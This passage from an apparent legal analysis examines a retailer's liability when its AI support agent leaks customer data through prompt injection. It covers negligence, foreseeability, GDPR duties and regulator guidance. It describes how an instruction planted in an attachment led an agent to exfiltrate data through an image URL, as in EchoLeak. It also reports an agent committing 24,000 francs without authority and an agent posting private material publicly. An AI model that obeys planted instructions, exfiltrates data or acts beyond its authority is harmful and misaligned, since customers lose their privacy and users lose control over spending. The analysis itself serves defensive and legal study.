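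If the limits stop nine leaks in ten, as in the example, the yearly chance of a leak without them must exceed about 0.83 percent. Suppose each serious attempt against the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Nine independent attempts a year would then make the yearly chance about 0.9 percent. The retailer would argue that it had never seen a serious attempt, and the customer would reply that the retailer could not have detected one from its logs.

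The size of the loss is also uncertain. If a leak would cost $2 million, the break-even point rises to 3 percentage points, more than the entire 2 percent risk in the example. If a leak would cost $20 million, the break-even point falls to 0.3 points.

Uncertainty therefore matters most for expensive precautions. If the retailer could remove an unused search tool for $2,000, doing so would be worthwhile even if it reduced the yearly chance of the $8 million leak by just one in 4,000. English judges do not usually write the comparison as a formula, but they weigh similar factors. In 1966 the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled on a fire that began when oil from a ship ignited in Sydney Harbour. It held that a reasonable person would guard against even a very small chance of harm if the possible damage was great enough.

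If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a precaution was worthwhile, the customer loses because the customer has the burden of proof. The retailer can also ask the court not to overestimate the probability of the leak, since a leak seems more likely after it has happened. A risk assessment written before the leak would help both sides by showing what the retailer knew and what it decided to spend.

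### How scholars would adapt the test to AI

*Operational Agency* argues that a developer's failure to test its system with rigorous attacks would be strong evidence of a breach. The closest equivalent for a deployer would be a failure to test its own configuration. A retailer, for example, could check whether an instruction planted in a delivery note changes the recipient of a reply. This is a modest demand if the vendor has already tested the model, and only the retailer knows which data and connectors it has combined.

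But a duty to investigate risks can discourage companies from looking for them. In an article summarised in The ALI Adviser, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, because the doctrine is flexible and takes account of a technology's wider benefits. He warns, however, that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for risks or disclose them. A retailer has the same incentive, because a test report that describes an unfixed weakness would be valuable evidence for a customer who sued.

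Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction doctrine. If an AI system injures someone by doing something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft or deceit, the injured person could put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This could help customers who can't obtain a developer's internal records. The doctrine might be harder to apply to prompt injection, because the defendant could argue that the agent resembled an honest clerk whom a thief had tricked.

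Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, goes further and proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared planning, in which people who act together keep their plans consistent and respond to one another. An AI agent only imitates this, so Yao wants its design to make up for what is missing. The standard has four requirements:

- Before a high-risk action, the agent must describe what it will do and obtain confirmation. Actions are high-risk if they are irreversible, affect third parties or have significant financial or legal consequences.
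- When the agent gives advice that someone may rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long or sensitive tasks, it must keep checking that its actions still serve the user's goals.
- The developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange meetings or a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Under Yao's proposal, the developer or deployer could be liable if the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step. A user who had knowingly let the agent make payments without restriction might share the blame.

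The standard is mainly for developers, but a deployer that controls permissions or logs could also fall short of it. Yao argues that courts could apply it easily because they would only have to check whether certain features exist. That is an advantage over asking a jury to estimate the chance of an attack. The records requirement also matters in practice, because a court could draw an unfavourable conclusion about the company being sued if logs it controlled were missing.

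However, the proposal has serious gaps as a test for data leaks. Read literally, the confirmation rule would apply to every reply to a customer, since each one affects a third party. That would be as unworkable as the six agencies' advice on data leaving the network. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts and that nobody has tested the standard in practice. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that such prompts can stop very little even when they appear. A prompt also appears only when the system recognises an action, and in EchoLeak the data left when a browser loaded an image.

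Yao mentions sandboxes and narrower permissions as ways to meet the four requirements, but none of the requirements directly limits how much private data an agent can read. The Hand formula would account for this access, because access to unnecessary records increases L. A court could use Yao's list to examine how a company supervised its agent, but it would still need the ordinary test to decide whether the agent should have had the data.

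### "Everyone configures agents this way"

*AI and the Law Series overview*, a guide from the law firm Wilk Auslander, reports that courts have so far tended to hold the deploying company responsible for what its AI system does. The parties then dispute whether the company deployed the system reasonably. Och expects defendants to argue that no settled standard existed and that they followed the prevailing practice.

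The retailer would first have to prove that the practice exists. Sales figures for a product do not show how its buyers set permissions. If the evidence showed that some retailers restricted their agents and others did not, the retailer would be in much the same position as the tug owner.

Proof of a genuine custom would still help the deployer, particularly if the plaintiff argues that it should have taken an unusual precaution. If no retailer of any size had managed to run a support agent with CaMeL's policies, a jury could reasonably infer that the burden was high. Custom is a much weaker defence when the missing restriction would have been easy to add and would not have affected the agent's ordinary work, because companies may all have left it out for the same bad reason, such as wanting to launch quickly.

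### "We used the vendor's default"

A small retailer can't inspect a language model, so it can sensibly rely on a specialist. The default setting is also some evidence of what the vendor considered safe enough for an ordinary customer. The researchers who found EchoLeak knew of no setting that would have stopped it, so a court could not call a company careless for leaving Copilot's defaults unchanged.

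The defence weakens when the vendor offers a safer setting and explains what it is for. Switching it on may have few drawbacks beyond the loss of some features. A retailer that connected its customer database to ChatGPT but left Lockdown Mode off, for instance, would have to explain why keeping those features was worth the risk.

The retailer also decides whether to connect 40,000 customer records or none, and this choice may change the expected loss more than any product setting. Following the vendor's instructions is evidence of care, but it does not show that the retailer chose a suitable product for the job.

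### "No perfect defence exists"

No known method reliably stops a language model from following planted instructions, so the retailer can fairly say that it could not have eliminated the risk. Because negligence law does not require a company to guarantee safety, this is a good answer to a customer who argues that the leak alone proves carelessness, or that the retailer should have bought a filter that never fails.

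The outbound limits in the example are worth adopting even though they leave a 0.2 percent chance of a leak. The radios that Hand expected tugs to carry were also imperfect. He called them "reasonably reliable" if maintained. A retailer that knew its model could not reliably refuse an attack had a stronger reason to restrict what the agent could read and send.

The customer might go further and argue that if nobody can make such an agent safe, the retailer should not have used one. The burden of that precaution would be whatever the agent is worth to the retailer. Suppose it saves the retailer $1 million a year. With outbound limits in place, the expected loss from a leak is $16,000, so giving up the agent would cost far more than the loss it would prevent, and using the agent is not careless.

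*The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to defend even large risks by pointing to the enormous benefits of AI agents. That argument would fail for the retailer that left out the limits. Its agent was worth $1 million a year, but the retailer could have removed most of the risk for $60,000 and kept nearly all of that benefit. The court would compare the cost of the limits, including any lost usefulness, with the expected loss they would have prevented, and would not count the rest of the agent's value.

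## Would the attack count as foreseeable, and which losses could be recovered?

A retailer that left out a $60,000 precaution worth $144,000 a year was probably careless, but its customers can recover compensation only if they also prove duty, causation and a kind of loss that the law compensates. The retailer will probably contest duty and causation by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

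### Where foreseeability enters

American courts split causation into two elements. Factual cause exists if the harm would not have happened had the company been careful. Proximate cause exists if the harm is connected closely enough to the carelessness for the company to have to pay for it.

Cecil Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and in most states considers whether the harm was foreseeable, though courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage. In deciding breach, the jury considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, much as in the Hand formula. In deciding proximate cause, it asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk.

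The retailer would prefer to win on the question of duty, because a judge can then dismiss the case before the customer sees any of the retailer's records.

### Abungu's argument about design choices

Some legal scholars doubt that these tests can work for AI. They ask how a court could expect a reasonable person to predict what a system will do if the people who built it cannot.

Abungu replies that the unpredictability results from developers' choices. Engineers define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, as the designer of a coffee machine ignores where the beans come from. AI developers choose huge neural networks over simpler models that people can inspect, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better. They also set a goal without specifying how the model should reach it. Abungu argues that developers who chose performance over predictability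 should not escape liability on the ground that their product was unpredictable.

A modest proposed reform would have judges treat any personal injury caused by an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable at the duty stage. For example, if a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moved a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient died, the family would not have to show that the developer could have predicted that particular error. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careful and whether the death was too remote from any carelessness.

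One objection is that this technology is inherently opaque. Abungu answers that developers could still have made different trade-offs, but a more transparent model, such as a decision tree, cannot answer a customer's email. For many products, the real choice was whether to use a language model at all. Abungu largely accepts this, writing that the risks are inseparable from the benefits. The argument is therefore a better reason to make developers bear the cost of unpredictability than to find any particular decision careless.

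Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that carry out many steps with little or no supervision. The support agent may well be autonomous enough, since Abungu's examples include agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. But most data leaks cause no physical injury, and the retailer is a deployer rather than a developer.

Part of the reasoning does apply to the retailer. It chose to let the model search the whole database and pick email recipients, when an ordinary program could have done both, although it did not choose the neural network itself. It could have reversed those choices far more cheaply than a developer could replace a neural network.

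A customer may not need a relaxed foreseeability test, because prompt injection is a well-documented danger. The reform would matter more if a leak led to physical harm, for instance if the agent disclosed a customer's home address to a violent former partner. Even then, it would help the customer only in a claim against the developer.

### The kind of harm and the exact route

The leak will sound foreseeable when the customer describes it and like a freak accident when the retailer does. The customer will say that an outsider tricked an agent into disclosing personal data. The retailer will say that an instruction in an attachment made the agent put data into the address of an image, which an employee's browser then requested from a server nobody at the retailer had heard of.

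Most American courts can find a breach of duty even if the exact injury was not foreseeable. Proximate cause is less certain, and Abungu notes that a claim can still fail on that element if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. The House of Lords took the broader view in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the defendant was still liable because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable.

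Published warnings make it harder for the retailer to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. In *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023), a former employee sued a company that runs airport shops after ransomware attackers took the Social Security numbers of current and former employees. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim because the former employee had not alleged that the company knew it faced a particular threat. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated the claim. It inferred that a company with $1 billion in sales, more than 10,000 employees and a large database could have foreseen an attack, especially since the industry had received warnings about ransomware.

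That inference would be weaker against a small shop, but the shop could still have read the warnings. By June 2025, Willison had named the lethal trifecta and Aim had published EchoLeak. The six agencies' guidance followed in May 2026. A company that lost data through Copilot in January 2025 could plausibly say that the attack was a surprise, but after a similar leak in December 2026, a company could claim only that the details were.

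The retailer's best reply is that nearly all the published leaks were demonstrations by researchers, so a theft by prompt injection was merely possible, and Georgia's courts do not require anyone to guard against what is merely possible. This argument has some force if the court asks whether prompt injection in particular was foreseeable, but little if it asks about the theft of customer data, which is common. The *Paradies* judges asked about cyberattacks in general.

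Lawyers expect juries to be unsympathetic to companies that say an AI system surprised them. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That prediction concerns systems that exceed their intended limits, and a jury might react differently if a thief deceived the agent.

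A novel attack route can still help the retailer dispute breach and causation. The retailer did not breach its duty by leaving the route open if a careful company would not have known to block it. If the precaution it left out would not have blocked the route, the omission did not cause the loss.

### When the thief's crime breaks the chain

The retailer can also blame the thief. When a stranger deliberately commits a crime, courts often treat it as a "superseding cause" that relieves a careless party of liability, unless that party should have anticipated the crime.

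The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the exception in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). UPMC, a hospital group, required its employees to provide bank details, tax forms and Social Security numbers. Thieves stole the data of all 62,000 current and former employees and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had stored the data on internet-connected computers without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks.

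UPMC argued that the thieves had created the danger. The court answered that UPMC had created the opportunity for theft by collecting the data and storing it in that way, so the theft was "within the scope of the risk". The *Paradies* judges reasoned similarly under Georgia law. They found the attack foreseeable and therefore held that the attackers' crime did not shield the company.

A federal court in California applied the same idea to a longer chain of events, according to Inside Class Actions' *California District Court Dissects Data Breach Case Allowing Some Claims to Proceed* (2022). A criminal used data stolen from the phone company Mint Mobile to take over a customer's phone number, then used the number to steal about $466,000 in cryptocurrency. The judge held that the customer had adequately alleged proximate cause despite the criminal's later acts.

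The exception makes sense because the main purpose of securing customer data is to stop thieves. If a theft always excused the company, it would never be liable for the losses the duty is mainly meant to prevent. The retailer's position is, if anything, weaker than UPMC's, because its own agent looked up the records and sent them out. But the exception covers only the danger that made the conduct careless. If someone bribed a database administrator to copy the same records, the retailer's failure to limit its agent would be irrelevant.

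### Whether the retailer owes its customers a duty

Courts disagree about where a duty to protect personal data comes from. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court based it on an old rule that anyone whose actions create a risk must take reasonable care. The lower courts had refused to recognise a duty, partly because they feared a flood of lawsuits and partly because no company can prevent every breach. A dissenting judge in the lower appeal court pointed out that a duty need not prevent all harm. *Dittman* concerned employees' data, but its reasoning should extend to customers' data, because the retailer also chose to collect and store it.

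Georgia's courts have moved more cautiously. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court decided *McConnell*, in which the Department of Labor had disclosed people's personal information by mistake. The court rejected a general duty "to all the world" but left open whether some other rule might create a duty. The *Paradies* judges found a duty in the relationship between employer and employee. In October 2025 a Georgia appeal court revived a claim against a urology practice that held data on more than 79,000 patients and employees (Bloomberg Law, *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal*, 2025). *Emerging issues in data breach litigation* (Berlinger and Cole, 2025) explains that the court found the *Paradies* reasoning persuasive. A shop's customers are less like employees than a doctor's patients are, and the retailer would stress that difference.

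The Georgia Supreme Court also suggested in *Collins* (2019) that when criminals steal data, the victims can more easily show that they face a real danger but may find it harder to prove that the company was careless. The opposite may be true when an agent attaches the wrong customer's record to a reply, because the mistake looks careless but the stranger who receives the record may delete it.

All of these courts decided only whether a claim could go ahead, and had to assume the claimants' allegations were true. The *Paradies* judges warned that the next stage, when the claimant needs evidence, might be harder.

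### Losses that are only money

Even a customer who has lost money to a thief may be unable to recover it, because negligence law generally does not compensate financial loss unless it comes with injury to a person or damage to property. Courts adopted this economic-loss rule because one careless act can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people.

The Oregon Court of Appeals applied it to a data breach in *Eldred v. Oregon Anesthesiology Group* (2026). Hackers had exploited a flaw in another company's firewall to reach the data of at least 750,000 patients. The patient who sued alleged that someone had used his debit account details to make fraudulent purchases. The court dismissed the claim because he had lost only money and had no special relationship with the medical group that would oblige it to protect his finances.

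He argued that the rule should not apply because the victims were a limited group and their losses were foreseeable. The judges rejected both arguments. They had already dismissed a claim by another limited group, 365,000 patients whose unencrypted records an employee had left in a car overnight. They held that foreseeability alone cannot overcome the rule. He also could not rely on federal and state data-security statutes, because they set standards of conduct but did not create the special relationship he needed.

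In *Dittman*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took the opposite view, holding that people can recover purely financial losses if the company broke a duty that exists independently of any contract. The employees' claim met that test because UPMC's duty arose from its decision to collect and store their data. The retailer's customers could therefore have a good claim in Pittsburgh but none in Portland, even if the leak and the fraudulent purchases were the same.

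The patient in Oregon alleged that the medical group had promised to protect his data, but he did not sue for breach of contract. Contract claims over data security often fail too. The *Paradies* judges dismissed one because the former employee could not identify any agreement about data security. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Philadelphia Casino Data Breach* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania judge dismissed a similar claim against a casino that year, partly because the casino's privacy policy disclaimed any guarantee that personal information would stay secure.

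### Data that leaked but nobody has misused

After most leaks, most of the people affected have not yet lost money. In federal court, they must first prove standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can remedy.

The leading case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), which is unrelated to the *Paradies* case. TransUnion, a credit agency, had marked thousands of people's files with a misleading alert that their names matched those of suspected terrorists or criminals. The US Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose alerts had gone to other companies could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed inside TransUnion and the risk of future disclosure was too speculative.

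The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied this to stolen data in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025). Elephant's website automatically filled in the driver's licence number of anyone seeking a quote. The claimants alleged that hackers collected numbers this way, and the breach affected nearly 3 million people. Two of the four claimants had found their numbers on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data, and the court allowed them to seek damages. It compared their injury to the public disclosure of private facts, a wrong that American courts have long recognised. The other two knew only that the hackers had their numbers, and the court held that they lacked standing because disclosure to the hackers alone was not public.

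The court did not count the risk of future fraud as an injury either. Under an earlier Fourth Circuit decision, even a 33 percent chance of identity theft was too low. The time the claimants had spent checking their accounts did not give them standing, since people cannot create standing by guarding against a harm that is not imminent. One claimant also complained of spam calls, but Elephant's breach had not included phone numbers.

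Customers will often have a weaker case after a prompt injection attack, because the agent typically sends the data to one attacker's server and they may never learn what happened to it next. They would have a stronger case after a leak like the one on GitHub that Alhindi described, in which an agent copied private material into public view.

The type of data also matters. In a very similar case about driver's licence numbers, the Seventh Circuit had ruled in 2023 that only potentially embarrassing or intimate details count. The Fourth Circuit required only a good reason to keep the information private. A pharmacy's order histories could meet both tests, while a record of who bought garden chairs might meet neither.

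An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest criticises the *Holmes* decision for misapplying *TransUnion* and creating three conflicts between appeal courts. Elephant asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the parties settled. *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the petition's dismissal in May left the ruling in place.

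Two restaurant cases from the Eleventh Circuit show how much depends on what happens to the data. The court found that a customer who sued the chain PDQ after a breach, but had already cancelled his cards and alleged no misuse, had no standing, according to Proskauer's *Circuit Split Deepens as Eleventh Circuit Rejects Risk of Identity Theft Theory*. When hackers offered card data from Chili's restaurants for sale, the same court accepted this as an injury, as Inside Class Actions' *Eleventh Circuit Holds Having Payment Information Posted to Dark Web Establishes Standing* (2023) reports.

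State courts can set their own rules, and these differ too. In *Collins*, the Georgia Supreme Court accepted an imminent and substantial risk of identity theft as an injury. In the 2012 case of the records left in a car, Oregon's Supreme Court ruled that the threat of future harm is not enough for a negligence claim. Statutes can also make claims easier to prove. In May 2026 the California Supreme Court held that patients suing under the state's medical-records law need only show "a significant risk of unauthorized access", according to California Courts Newsroom's *Actual Viewing Not Vital for Liability Over Medical Data Leak* (2026). Some statutes also set a fixed sum for damages, so claimants do not have to prove how much they lost.

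### Whether the missing precaution would have stopped this attack

Suppose a customer loses money, sues in Pennsylvania, and proves that the retailer carelessly failed to restrict its agent. The customer must still prove factual cause, meaning that the missing precaution would probably have prevented that particular loss. The barge owner in *Carroll Towing* was not held responsible for the collision damage because factual cause was missing.

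The carelessness that is easiest to prove may not help the customer recover its losses. If staff approval stops only 13.6 percent of attacks, as in Anthropic's experiment, an attack would probably have succeeded even with it. Outbound limits that stop nine leaks in ten would probably have prevented the leak. But an average is weak evidence about a single attack. A limit might stop every leak through web requests and none through email, so the court would want to know how the data got out.

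| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Whose data did the agent open? | Every tool call, with its time and the records it returned |
| Why did the agent send the data? | Everything the agent had read in that session, with the source of each part |
| How did the data get out? | Sent emails, firewall and DNS logs, and requests for images from employees' browsers |
| Which limits were in force? | Dated copies of the agent's permissions, allowlist and product settings |
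| Did someone approve the action? | What the approval prompt displayed, who approved it and how long they took |
| Did this leak cause the customer's loss? | The exact fields that left, for comparison with the data the thief used |

The agent's log may not be enough, because in a leak like EchoLeak the request that sends the data out comes from the employee's browser and might appear only in the company's network logs.

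With these records, an expert can test a fixed rule fairly easily. If the log contains the destination and the retailer kept a copy of the proposed allowlist, anyone can check whether the list would have blocked the request. A filter or a safer model is harder to test because it may respond differently each time. The expert would have to replay the session many times with the precaution on. If the precaution stopped the attack in 70 of 100 replays, it would probably have stopped the original. But the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model before the trial, so the retailer should try to run these tests and save the results soon after an incident.

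The records may also show that the precaution the customer says was missing would not have prevented the leak. Suppose the agent sent the data to an expired domain that was still on the vendor's approved list, as in the Salesforce case. An allowlist containing that domain would not have stopped the leak, so the customer would have to argue that a careful company would have reviewed the list. The customer could avoid this problem by claiming that the agent should have been able to open only one customer's record per session. However the data got out, the agent could not have leaked records it had never opened. That claim would help every customer except the one whose record the agent needed for that session.

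Customers rarely have any of this information when they sue. The *Paradies* judges acknowledged that a victim may know only what the company disclosed in its breach notice, and they did not require a detailed account of the company's security. The customer can request the logs later, and any gaps in them may count against the retailer.

Customers must also connect the leak to harm they suffered afterwards. On 12 February 2026, a federal judge in Kansas dismissed a claim against a grocery supplier because a former employee had not connected her injuries to its breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Associated Wholesale Grocers Beats Second Suit Over 2023 Breach* (2026). The same day, a judge in Michigan dismissed a negligence claim against a manufacturer because the employees had not adequately alleged any damage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grede Holdings Beats Employees' Lawsuit Over 2025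 Data Breach* (2026). A few weeks earlier, a federal judge had let a negligence claim by three workers in Georgia proceed, according to Mealey's *Only Employees' Negligence Claim Over Cyberattack Remains After Dismissal* (2026).

### The position in England

English courts reach results similar to those of the American standing test by asking whether the claimant has suffered damage. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd tried to sue Google on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users, alleging that it had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. He suggested damages of £750 each for losing control of their data, or about £3 billion in total.

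The UK Supreme Court rejected Lloyd's claim. It held that under the Data Protection Act 1998, which has since been replaced, a breach alone did not entitle anyone to compensation. Each person had to prove financial loss or distress, and Lloyd had avoided individual evidence so that he could claim for everyone at once. *TransUnion* creates a similar difficulty for American class actions, because every class member must have standing to recover damages.

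*Lloyd* was a statutory claim over something Google itself had done. *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) is closer to the support agent case, because outsiders attacked a retailer, installing malicious software on its tills and affecting about 14 million people. One customer sought £5,000 for distress, and the High Court struck out his negligence claim. The judge saw no need for a separate duty of care where data-protection legislation already imposed duties, and held that distress short of a recognised psychiatric illness is not damage in negligence. An English customer who suffered only worry from an attack on the support agent would therefore have to rely on data-protection law.

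## What do data-protection and security statutes require?

A customer in England who has suffered only worry can still claim under the UK's post-Brexit version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A regulator can also enforce the GDPR against the retailer, even if nobody sues and no data has leaked. The retailer is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. A vendor that hosts the support agent and handles the data on the retailer's instructions is a "processor" and has its own security duty.

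### The duty to secure personal data

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. A company has to consider the state of the art, the cost of each measure, what it does with the data, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. These factors are close to those in the Hand formula, so a data-protection authority would probably expect limits on an agent's outbound communication when they cost far less than the losses they avoid.

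Article 32 of the GDPR also lists regular testing among the measures a company should have where appropriate. Negligence law can discourage testing, but a retailer that never tested its agent would struggle to defend its security under the GDPR.

Other articles limit access directly by requiring a company to use only the personal data needed for its purpose, and to build that limit into its systems and default settings. A company may therefore break the law as soon as it deploys a support agent that can open 40,000 records to answer one customer, even if no one attacks the agent.

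An authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 32 of the GDPR. The maximum doubles for breaking the regulation's basic principles, which include the limit on unnecessary data. In October 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after hackers took the data of 6.6 million people. An alarm sounded within ten minutes of the intrusion, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. The ICO also criticised Capita for failing to stop the intruders from gaining wider privileges and moving between systems. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with access to a whole database creates a similar weakness.

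### Whether a successful attack proves poor security

In 2019, hackers attacked Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the data of millions of people appeared on the internet. Many sued because they feared that someone would misuse it. A Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the GDPR. The Court ruled in *Cybercrime* (2023) that a national court cannot infer from the breach alone that the agency's security was inadequate, and must examine the actual measures. But the agency has to prove that those measures were appropriate.

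Under the second ruling, if the evidence about the retailer's security is evenly balanced, a customer claiming under the GDPR wins on that point, whereas a customer suing in negligence loses. Gaps in the agent's logs therefore hurt the retailer more under the GDPR than in negligence. The retailer cannot rely on an expert's report to fill them, because the court also held that such a report is not always necessary or sufficient (Clifford Chance, 2023). The retailer can still argue that no defence is perfect, since it has to show that its precautions were suitable, not that they made an attack impossible.

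The thief's crime is also a weaker excuse under the GDPR. If a breach of the regulation harms a company's customers, the company must compensate them unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. The retailer might prove this if someone bribed a database administrator despite sound controls, but it is unlikely to if its own AI agent had unnecessary access to the records and sent them out.

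The Court of Justice also accepted that fear of misuse can be damage, but the fear must be well-founded and specific, according to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a note on the case. A month after the Bulgarian ruling, the court considered a German shop whose staff had handed a customer's documents to a stranger and recovered them within about half an hour. It held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough if the stranger had never learned what the documents contained. The retailer could make the same argument if the support agent attached the wrong record to a reply and the recipient deleted it unread, but not if someone had deliberately stolen the data.

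In November 2024, in a case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further and treated loss of control over personal data as damage in itself. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. At that rate, claims from all 40,000 of the retailer's customers would total €4 million.

New EU rulings no longer bind British courts, but the Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). A pension administrator had posted police officers' statements to old addresses. The court held that the officers could claim without proving that anyone had opened the envelopes, provided their fear of misuse was well-founded. It also held that the law set no minimum level of seriousness for such claims.

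### What regulators have said about agents

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, has given the most specific advice. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) adopts Meta's Rule of Two as a minimum and applies it to an agent that answers email automatically. The AEPD writes that a configuration in which the agent reads unchecked messages, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts by itself "should not be allowed".

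The AEPD's guidance is stricter than the advice of the six security agencies, which did not rule out the combination. Its example closely matches a support agent with access to the whole customer database. The AEPD allows an agent to combine unchecked input with sensitive data if a person supervises its actions. The example assumes unrestricted access, so a retailer could argue that it doesn't cover an agent limited to one customer's record and a fixed reply address. The guidance is not a statute, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, and a Spanish retailer that ignored it would need a good explanation.

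According to the AEPD, a company that adds an agent must assess the risks again, even if it had already assessed the same work when staff did it. It may also need a data protection impact assessment, the formal study that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses, depending on what the agent does. The AEPD wants companies to limit the data used at each step. For example, a program that checks the grammar of a reply does not need the customer's name, and the program that sends the reply does not need to analyse its contents.

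The AEPD lists data theft through an image's web address, the method EchoLeak used, as a known threat. A company that lost data this way after February 2026 would find it hard to argue that the method was unforeseeable. The AEPD also recommends regular audits of whether human supervision works, and warns against adding measures without evidence that they serve a purpose.

The ICO published its report on AI agents on 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The ICO says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. Its examples of poor implementation include agents connected to databases they do not need, and agents whose deployers cannot monitor them, stop them or control further sharing of data. The report also covers attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May.

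However, the ICO's *Next steps* tells readers not to treat the report as guidance or as a statement of what the regulator expects. A customer could cite the report as evidence that the dangers were known, but it would be weak evidence that the law required a particular setting.

### Federal enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, instead relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In *Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel company that hackers had breached three times, a federal appeals court confirmed that careless data security can meet this test. A company that promises better security than it provides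 can also violate the ban on deceptive practices.

The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol-delivery service, involved leftover access, which can also build up as a support agent collects connectors. In 2018 Drizly gave an executive access to its code for a one-day programming event and never withdrew it. Two years later, an intruder used the executive's reused password to enter the account, found credentials there, and took the data of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC's 2023 order required Drizly to delete data it did not need and to limit what it collected. The order also bound the chief executive personally, including at some future companies.

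In *LabMD* (2018), an appeals court overturned an FTC order because it required a "reasonable" security programme without saying what the company had to do. Later orders have been more specific. They commonly last 20 years and require outside assessments every two years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, though some use it to argue negligence per se.

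### California's fixed damages

California gives consumers a claim that avoids much of the difficulty of proving a loss. If a company's failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft or disclosure of certain personal data, each consumer can seek between $107 and $799 per incident, or their actual loss if higher. The state raised these amounts from $100 and $750 in January 2025 to match inflation, and the next adjustment is due in January 2027.

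If all 40,000 of the retailer's customers lived in California and qualified, the total would be between about $4.3 million and $32 million. But the claim applies mainly to companies that have yearly revenue above about $26.6 million or trade in large amounts of personal data. It also covers only some kinds of data, such as an email address with its password, or an unencrypted name together with a driving licence number, medical information, or a bank card number and its security code. Names, home addresses and order histories do not qualify.

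A leak of the support inbox could therefore cost a retailer more than a leak of the customer database, because customers sometimes email a photograph of their driving licence to prove their identity, or describe a medical condition to explain a return. A retailer that counted only the fields in its database would miss this liability. Retailers could reduce the risk by deleting such attachments once staff have checked them, or by blocking the agent's access to old correspondence.

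Consumers who seek the fixed sum still have to prove that the company's security was unreasonable. They must also first give the company 30 days to cure the violation, though improving security after the leak does not count as a cure.

### Health and financial data

American health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, cover hospitals, health insurers, most pharmacies and the vendors that handle patient data for them. These organisations must analyse their security risks, control access and keep records of activity. For most purposes other than treatment, they may use only the minimum data necessary. A pharmacy using a vendor's AI support agent would need a contract in which the vendor accepts its own duties under HIPAA.

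The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers lenders and other financial companies that are not banks, as well as retailers that issue their own credit cards. Such a retailer must limit each user's access to the customer data they need, encrypt that data, log activity and oversee its vendors. It generally must also commission a yearly penetration test, in which specialists try to break into its systems, unless it monitors those systems continuously. These duties are more specific than "reasonable security", and a retailer could easily overlook them when it connects an agent to its card accounts.

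### State laws that protect careful companies

Some states give companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised security framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company can defeat a negligence claim over a data breach by proving that it had a written security programme and complied with it. The programme must reasonably conform to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 international standards. The law takes account of the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. The defence does not cover breach-of-contract claims, FTC cases or claims under the GDPR.

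Texas's law, which took effect in September 2025, covers companies with fewer than 250 employees and protects them only from punitive damages, the extra sum a court can award to punish a defendant. Customers can still recover their losses. The requirements grow with the company:

| Employees | What the company needs for protection in Texas |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simple measures, such as password rules and staff training |
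| 20 to 99 | The basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit |
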